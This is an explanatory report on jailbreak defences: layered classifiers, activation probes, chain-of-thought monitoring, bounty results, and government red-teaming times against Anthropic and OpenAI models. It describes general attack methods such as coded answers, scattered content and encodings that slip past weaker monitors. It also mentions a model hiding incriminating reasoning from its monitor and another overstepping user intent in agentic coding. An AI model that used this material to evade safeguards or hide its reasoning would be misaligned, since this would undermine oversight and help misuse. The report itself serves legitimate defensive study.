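# How well refusals and safety classifiers resist universal jailbreaks in AI models

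## What refusals, safety classifiers and universal jailbreaks are

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards before they release a model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models or components that check the main model's inputs, outputs and sometimes its internal activity, and block whatever they flag. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what these safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field.

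All this applies to hosted models, which the developer runs on its computers and users reach over the internet. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can then remove its safeguards.

Developers build their strongest safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes special safeguards for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the safeguards of four leading models, covers the same threats and adds explosives. Protection against other harms is much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, Davies said that breaking one model's safeguards took about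 five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A screenshot of a chatbot being abusive is therefore poor evidence of how well it guards against weapons requests.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone opens an account with a commercial AI service and asks for help making a biological weapon. The steps below for handling that request combine what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and neither company necessarily uses all of them.

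The request first goes through an input check, a classifier that reads the prompt. OpenAI does this in two tiers to save compute. A fast classifier decides only whether a message touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the content in a list of threats, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk part. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar arrangement in which the first classifier sent about a tenth of traffic on to a second one that uses more compute. Since the first classifier escalates a request instead of refusing it, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it.

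The response a user sees after a block varies. When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older, weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An input check examines only the words of the request, so a disguised request may get past it. The main model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, then reads the conversation. It can decline outright or answer only the harmless part of the question. This layer needs no separate component, because the refusal is the answer the model writes.

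Other checks run while the model is composing. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and these carry information about what it is processing. A classifier can read them directly. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the activations, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The probe costs almost nothing to run, since the model has already computed ψ. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd token does not condemn a whole answer. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses activation classifiers as a tripwire: when one fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check looks at the content, and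 then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The drawback is that activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers afresh for each.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. OpenAI monitors chains of thought chiefly to catch models that misbehave on their own initiative. It is unclear how long this monitoring will stay useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

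An output check then reads the answer in small batches as it appears and can cut it off partway. Early output checks read only the answer, and attackers found that an answer in coded language can look harmless without the question that set up the code. Cunningham and colleagues describe a newer design, part of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, that reads the question and answer together.

The last layer is account review, which can happen after the conversation is over. It can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as repeated probing or a drift over many conversations towards something dangerous. According to its system card, OpenAI may respond with closer monitoring, tighter blocking, loss of access to the riskiest capabilities, or a ban. Review needs records, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason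 the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days. Review cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can interrupt a project that needs many more answers.

Adding layers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company's classifiers run separately from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers. OpenAI trains its refusals and its biology classifiers separately for the same reason. In OpenAI's own tests on a deliberately hard set of cybersecurity cases, its monitor caught 74.9% from the prompt, 79.8% from the model's output and 80.6% overall. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check caught it, unrelated misses would have given a combined figure of about 95%. For biology, the figures were 87.7%, 89.7% and 94.8%, where unrelated misses would have given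 almost 99%. Two checks by the same monitor therefore overlap heavily, especially in cybersecurity, and multiplying the failure rates of layers together will usually make a system seem safer than it is.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Most of this apparatus would be unnecessary if models learned to refuse reliably. They don't, partly because of how they learn. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, a company usually shows the system thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the system learns from these to recognise others. Recognition tends to fail on requests that look unlike the examples. The same harmful question can come in another language, inside a story or in small pieces, and Kumari points out in *Explained*, an article for the Business Standard, that safety training may not cover every framing. The New York Times report also describes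 how researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by changing the writing style of the request.

The other reason is that refusal training conflicts with the rest of a model's training, which rewards it for following instructions and being useful. Jailbreaks often work by making a forbidden request look like one a helpful assistant should answer. Developers can make the model more cautious, but then it starts to refuse requests from students and scientists.

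The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones shows up in OpenAI's biology tests, which test the model without its classifiers. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to dual-use prompts (those useful for both legitimate and harmful work) was 92.1%, 95.5%, 92.6% and 91.1%. The share of harmless prompts that the models did not refuse was 84.8%, 69.6%, 91.7% and 98.9%. From each model to the next, one figure rose and the other fell. The trade-off probably isn't inevitable, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. But GPT-5.6 Sol handled about one in eleven dual-use prompts unsafely, on a test set that includes prompts from red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards), so it needs another safeguard, such as a classifier.

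In data from a public attack competition that Davies's institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but the effect was small compared with what companies gained by working on safeguards directly. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people thought models might become smart enough to recognize such tricks.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

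*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak in terms of a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to P and submits the result, T(P), instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer does what P asked for. The judge compares the answer with P because T(P) may bear little resemblance to it, and an answer that only addressed the disguised version would be useless to the attacker.

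In this notation, a jailbreak is more universal the more values of P the same T works for, so universality is a matter of degree. With a narrow jailbreak, T works only for particular requests or circumstances, and the attacker has to find a new one for the next request. With a universal jailbreak, the same T works for most values of P in a field. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but other testers set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scheme scores scope from zero (a single action or target) to three (at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, with no redesign in between).

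Automated attacks that search for text able to defeat refusals across many requests date from 2023, and researchers and companies built many later defences in response.

Why should breadth matter so much? Because a weapon or a serious cyberattack is a project, with many questions along the way. Here is a made-up example. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that each needs one usable answer, and that a jailbreak gets a usable answer 75% of the time. If the attacker has one try at each step, the chance of getting through all ten is

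0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Now allow three independent tries at each step. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98.4%, and the chance of getting through all ten steps becomes

(1 − 0.25³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. So a method that fails a quarter of the time can still carry a long project, provided that it works on every kind of step. A narrow jailbreak does not meet that condition. If it covers three of the ten steps and has no effect on the other seven, those seven factors are zero, the product is zero, and no amount of retrying will change that. The attacker must find further jailbreaks or get the missing answers elsewhere.

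Attackers are less likely to succeed at longer projects. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between user and model, so it worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task. With the same 75% success rate and three tries per turn, the chance of getting through all 100 turns of a project falls to about 21%. With one try per turn, an attacker would need a method that works 99.3% of the time to have a 50% chance of getting through them all.

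The example makes the attack look easier than it is in several ways. Retries are rarely independent, since a classifier that has blocked a request will tend to block a close copy. Even with unlimited retries, the ten-step project would also produce a little over three blocked requests on average, which account review could find. And the attacker has to know which answers are good. In its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a technique a lower grade if it takes an expert to pick out the outputs that work. On the other hand, a library book or an unprotected model may be able to supply some of the steps, leaving fewer that have to get past the safeguards.

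### What a jailbreak is not

News stories about jailbreaks often cover two other security problems as well. In prompt injection, someone attacks an honest user by hiding instructions in a web page, document or tool result that the model will read while working for that user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The other problem is a model doing something harmful or unauthorised that nobody asked for, with no attacker involved. OpenAI tests for all three separately, and results on one don't carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers, but it had a greater tendency to go beyond what users intended in agentic coding work, where the model acts through tools over many steps. OpenAI also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for a user trying to override the instructions an app's builder has given the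 model, which is close to jailbreaking. This report is about users who deliberately seek forbidden help.

People who work on this problem hold roughly three views about how far to rely on the safeguards. One is that layered classifiers can work well enough if the jailbreaks that still get through are either narrow or take a lot of resources to find, which is what Anthropic aimed for with Fable 5. Another is that determined attackers can break every such safeguard, as Davies and his team had done with every model they had tested. The third is that access should depend on who the user is, because in dual-use work the same request can be routine from one person and dangerous from another.

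## The view that layered classifiers can hold

People who hold this view accept that classifiers may not stop every jailbreak. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, a US government order led the company to suspend the model. In its response, Anthropic restated its aim that any jailbreak be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring shut down any that succeed.

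A jailbreak that works on only a narrow range of requests is of little use to an attacker, and fewer attackers succeed when jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find. But once someone has found a method, anyone who obtains it can use it easily. The effort of discovery therefore limits misuse only if the finder keeps the method private or the developer notices and closes the gap.

To keep jailbreaks narrow, Anthropic has its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A trick that shifts the boundary slightly then gets the attacker only some routine security work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any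 earlier model, at some inconvenience to legitimate users.

OpenAI reasons similarly. When it previewed GPT-5.6, it wrote that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse. It argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so it puts barriers all along the chain. The company also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours, or about a month on a thousand such chips. That figure measures the effort OpenAI put into the search and doesn't establish how hard a jailbreak is to find.

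Adam Gleave came to this view after doubting it. He runs FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the AI Security Leaderboard, and has spent a decade on adversarial robustness, the study of how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, says he was until recently "fairly bearish" about such defences, and links the change partly to the rise of reasoning in models. Gleave had already discussed why stacking imperfect protections might work in a September 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. His optimism is qualified, since the leaderboard's results were mixed across the major models, and good defences may be possible even if some companies haven't built them.

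### From written rules to a classifier

Most of the published evidence for this view comes from one line of work at Anthropic, which began in January 2025 with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team reasoned that a novice attempting a complex and dangerous scientific process would need a model's answers to cover nearly every step, be specific enough to act on, and be reliable, because the novice couldn't check them. A defence largely succeeds if it prevents the answers from meeting any one of these requirements, so the team measured its defence against universal jailbreaks rather than every answer that leaked.

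The method starts with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the restricted side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted side is just as important, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry will tend to flag all chemistry. Since the rules are text, developers can change what a classifier covers by editing them and retraining it. Anthropic was still using this method in the summer of 2026, when it rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt harmless uses in detail.

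Next, the team turns the rules into training data. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The team expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, it adds ordinary harmless requests. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

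This partly closes the gaps that refusal training leaves, since Anthropic can generate as many examples as its budget allows. But the examples are still based on techniques that someone at the company, or one of its models, could think of.

The team uses this data to train two language models as classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. The team also trains it to block attempts to set up a code with the main model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

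After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training it takes some care. Let z(t) be the classifier's raw score at token t and σ(z(t)) the same score squeezed into a probability. The obvious approach is to compare σ(z(t)) at every token with the correct label for the finished answer. In use, though, the first score above the threshold ends the answer, and no later score can undo that. What counts is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, because only one token in each answer then gets corrected. So Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

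p(t) = (1 − ω)·σ(z(t)) + ω·(highest σ(z) up to token t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the classifier first learns to score every token sensibly and then learns to avoid false alarms that it could not reverse.

To measure each layer's contribution, the team ran a random sample of its red-teaming prompts against several configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training removed about an eighth of the successes, the input classifier six sevenths of the remainder, and the output classifier three quarters of what was left. The rate for the unprotected model is low, probably because attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained the information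 they wanted. These rates are per prompt, and most of the prompts were failed drafts, so an attacker who keeps revising may have a much better than 0.5% chance of eventually succeeding.

### What attackers managed in 2025

The prototype used classifiers built from the same model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming is the low end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues, who put the average at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

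None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant had six across all of their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues used that result in a rough model of a long project in which each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row would then be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). They offer the model only as an illustration, and this figure doesn't account for retries.

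Some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked. The highest scores came mostly from exploiting the automatic grader, either by softening the question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that accumulated points. Success also varied by question, with only four reports getting a passing answer to the hardest and more than 30 getting one to the easiest.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in deployment, not in the classifiers. That is fair as a judgement of the method, but an attacker could exploit either kind of flaw.

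The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A revised version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute than the unprotected model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to distinguish statistically from no change.

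The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a classifier for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the revised method to the prototype's wider constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The revised version supplied the evidence that the defence was practical, but it had faced only automated attacks. The evidence that the defence could withstand people came from the bounty hunters' attacks on the prototype, which was too strict to sell.

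From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public trial in which anyone could attack a chemical-weapons version of the classifiers by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two participants used methods that did not meet the contest's rules for universality.

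Anthropic argues that the trial was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally investigate accounts that kept setting them off and perhaps update the classifiers. Both points seem right to me, but the trial also limited participants in ways a real attack might not, since they had only a week and the top prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours comes to about two years of full-time work for one person, which would deter most hobbyists but not a well-funded group. The 3,700 hours also include everybody's failures, so the winners spent far less.

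### The 2026 successor

Further testing turned up two kinds of attack that got past the first design. One scatters harmful content through a longer text so that no part looks suspicious, and the other disguises the answer. Both tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and it got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This is a further drawback for attackers, since even a successful jailbreak can leave them with a weaker model. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, so somebody can probably find one that lowers it even less.

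The first remedy replaced the separate checks on input and output with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question from a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

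Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down by putting a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. The arithmetic is simple. Call the cost of running the large classifier on one exchange 1, and let the small classifier cost a third of that. If the small one screens all traffic and escalates a tenth of it, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

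or less than half of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. About 77% of that remaining cost comes from the first stage, which is also the share that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own system. Escalating less would hardly help: at 5% the total is still 0.38. The way to save more is to make the first stage cheaper.

A linear probe does this, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. With a first stage that costs next to nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, as theirs did, the calculation becomes

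0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

which is about an eighth of 0.43. The saving they measured between the two systems was also roughly eightfold.

There is a price for this design. Whatever the first stage misses never reaches the second, however good the second may be. So the probe has to be sensitive, and getting it there took a change in how the team trained it. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Consider a harmful answer that opens with a harmless introduction. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating the introduction as harmless, even though it is. The team therefore weights each token's contribution to the training error by

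w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

where z(t) is now the probe's smoothed score at token t, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Say that τ is 1 and that an answer has three parts, with scores of −3, −3 and 2. The last part gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe can rate the introduction as harmless almost without penalty. In an answer that is harmless throughout, a stray high score also attracts nearly all the weight, and training corrects it severely. That is what a developer would want, since a false alarm at any token can interrupt the whole answer.

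The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Using activations from every layer of the main model, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the larger of two separate classifiers, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange, and the system judges escalated exchanges by a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the separate classifier.

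The table gives the results for all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
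| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's well-known 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the rebuilt 2025 design. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

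The improvement in refusals depends more on which earlier figure is used for comparison. The 0.05% rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in the background. Anthropic compares it with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points and reports a drop of 87%. Compared with the 0.073% of the rebuilt 2025 design, the drop is about a third, and the two designs in between refused slightly less than the final one. The probe mainly reduced the compute the defence needs, at a refusal rate that was already low. That still matters a great deal, because a company is more likely to run a safeguard on all its traffic if it adds 1% to compute than if it adds a quarter.

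### When two layers are better than one

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. A small example shows how much the overlap between layers matters. Take two layers that each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. In general, however, the second number has to be the share that the second layer misses among attacks that have already passed the first. If it misses half of those, the combined figure is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. If both layers have exactly the same blind spots, the figure stays at 10% and the second layer adds nothing.

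Cunningham and colleagues checked this on their collection of past attacks. The scores of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the mixed pair also stopped more attacks. This makes sense because the probe uses the model's activations while the classifier uses the text. These results are evidence that the errors are partly independent, at least on static attacks, which are fixed in advance.

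A combined miss rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of attackers fail, because attackers can keep trying and reuse whatever works. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, a random attack gets past both once in 100 tries on average. If the layers share half their blind spots, it takes 20 tries. An attack that succeeds once may then get past both layers almost every time. Independence therefore makes the search longer but doesn't limit what an attacker gains from a successful search. This is fairly consistent with the view, whose holders claim only that jailbreaks will take a lot of effort.

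### What it means that nobody found one

The final system of 2026 went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, with rewards of up to $35,000. No one found a universal jailbreak, which had to make the model answer all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

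That vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, a majority, which meets the breadth requirement in Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak. The claim that there was "no universal jailbreak" is true here under the stricter test, which requires answers to all eight. How much this difference matters to an attacker depends on whether the missing answers are available elsewhere.

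Even on the strict test, a clean record over a limited time leaves a lot of room. If people like these participants find universal jailbreaks at random, on average one every T hours, then the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is

e^(−1736/T)

This falls below 5% only when T is less than about 580. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that such people could find one in less than 580 hours on average, which is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. The result is consistent with a system that would hold for 600 hours and also with one that would hold for 60,000.

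The ranking of the four designs is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the final system had been no more robust than the rebuilt 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the later designs. The counts alone don't establish that the final system is more robust, but I think it probably is, because its design closes gaps that attackers had used.

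A bigger weakness of this kind of evidence is that it depends on who took part. Cunningham and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that no attack on the two-stage cascade, which did not yet include the probe, had got all eight answers at a level of detail comparable to an undefended model in over 560,000 queries. In a footnote to the later paper, they add that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The two results are compatible because the bounty measured what its participants could do, and better-equipped people could do more. The final system may be stronger, but its published record comes from the same kind of bounty.

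Fable 5's record at launch is similar. An outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the calculation above, this only makes it unlikely that such testing would find them more often than about once every 330 hours. An external partner of Anthropic's sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. That is good evidence that copying a method from the internet no longer works, which probably stops most casual attackers. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had broken every model they had tried, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within what Anthropic called a brief initial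 testing window.

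## The view that every safeguard can be broken

The testers who made that progress on Fable 5 have supplied most of the evidence for a more pessimistic view. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. Davies, who leads the team, thinks the field is still far from stopping dedicated attackers, because his team has developed a more sophisticated attack each time the defences have improved. On this view, a developer should assume that a skilled team can break its next model's safeguards too.

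The companies concede much of this view. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.6 that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and repeated this two months later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So the dispute is mostly about how hard the jailbreaks are to find and how much protection that difficulty provides. Some researchers also argue mathematically that no model can resist every attack, but AISI bases its case on the results of its staff's own attacks.

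### Who the testers are and what they count as success

AISI has tested AI systems since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the end of 2025, though it may not have attacked the safeguards of every one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models.

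The article opens with four of its experts working on a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. The chatbot at first refused to help with a biological weapon. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced detailed instructions. As specialists with their own software, they were much better equipped than a hobbyist, but probably no better equipped than a hostile government's hackers.

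AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. It says its jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. These attacks therefore seem to avoid most of the loss of model ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured under some other attacks.

In its best-known comparison, between two models released six months apart, AISI measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. It warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. A successful attack in this comparison therefore proves that the safeguards failed, but not that anyone could have made a weapon with the answers.

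### Ten minutes and seven hours

The table lists the times that AISI, the companies and the press have made public. All of them are for expert attackers.

| System | Field of harm | Time needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, released 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack | AISI, December 2025 |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | AISI, December 2025 |
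| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies, undated talk |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies, undated talk |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time | Hacking | About 6 hours | The New York Times, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often "within hours" | OpenAI, July 2026 |

The first two rows are the source of the UK government's widely repeated claim of a roughly 40-fold improvement. The arithmetic is right, since seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, but the two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert only had to find and apply an attack that someone else had already invented and made public, so the ten minutes don't include the time spent inventing it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. The later system certainly could no longer be broken as quickly with a publicly available attack.

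The comparison also involves only two systems, and the gap between developers at one time is nearly as striking. According to Davies, some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If AISI had compared a well-defended older model with a poorly defended newer one, the time would have fallen. AISI acknowledges that progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

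The difference between fields is even larger. On the model in the third and fourth rows, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 30 times as long as breaking the others. Some components, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of request, and the other kinds depend on refusal training. AISI also suggests that a field with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests in it without annoying honest users. AISI has found gaps even in well-defended fields, including malicious requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

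SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also found gaps in the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra. It sent undisguised requests that it thought the model and its safeguards should refuse. They refused 82.9%, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in six still got an answer. Some of those answers may be fairly harmless, since SecureBio's assessment of Sol noted that the answers Sol's safeguards let through varied a lot in risk.

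Open-weight models are the easiest to break, and a summary of Davies's talk gives a 15-fold difference from closed systems. The developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. AISI warns that hosted models can have a milder form of this problem if the company lets customers retrain them or offers an interface without some of the safeguards.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

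### Why more capable models haven't solved it

General ability did little to help models resist attacks in the competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI. AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the average success rate of attacks against it, and got an R² of 0.097. This means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in the models' resistance, a correlation of about 0.31.

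That relationship is weak but not zero. GPQA measures only one kind of ability, and Davies calls it a flawed benchmark. The attacks also covered a range of harmful requests, so the result doesn't isolate biological misuse, where companies have put in the most work. Still, a relationship this weak seems unlikely to explain a 40-fold change, which AISI credits to the companies' work on defences.

Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack. If the main model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't, an attacker can use it to get requests past the monitor. A company that upgrades its model without upgrading its classifiers may therefore weaken its defence.

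This finding supports the pessimists only in part. It means that nobody should expect the problem to go away by itself, but also that a company can make its models considerably more resistant if it decides to spend the money. The difference between 30 minutes and five hours is partly due to what companies have chosen to fund.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of privileged access

AISI's most detailed result concerns GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The two worked in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI changing the system, and AISI attacking it again. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking.

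Some of these jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks that the model carried out on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. This should worry OpenAI most, because the company counts on attackers needing a new narrow jailbreak for each turn of a long project. A single jailbreak that works for the whole task removes that obstacle.

OpenAI's own search had produced more reassuring results. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated attackers had found and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on none. This is good evidence that the repair worked,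 but poor evidence about attacks the search had missed, because OpenAI tested only one attack that it already knew about.

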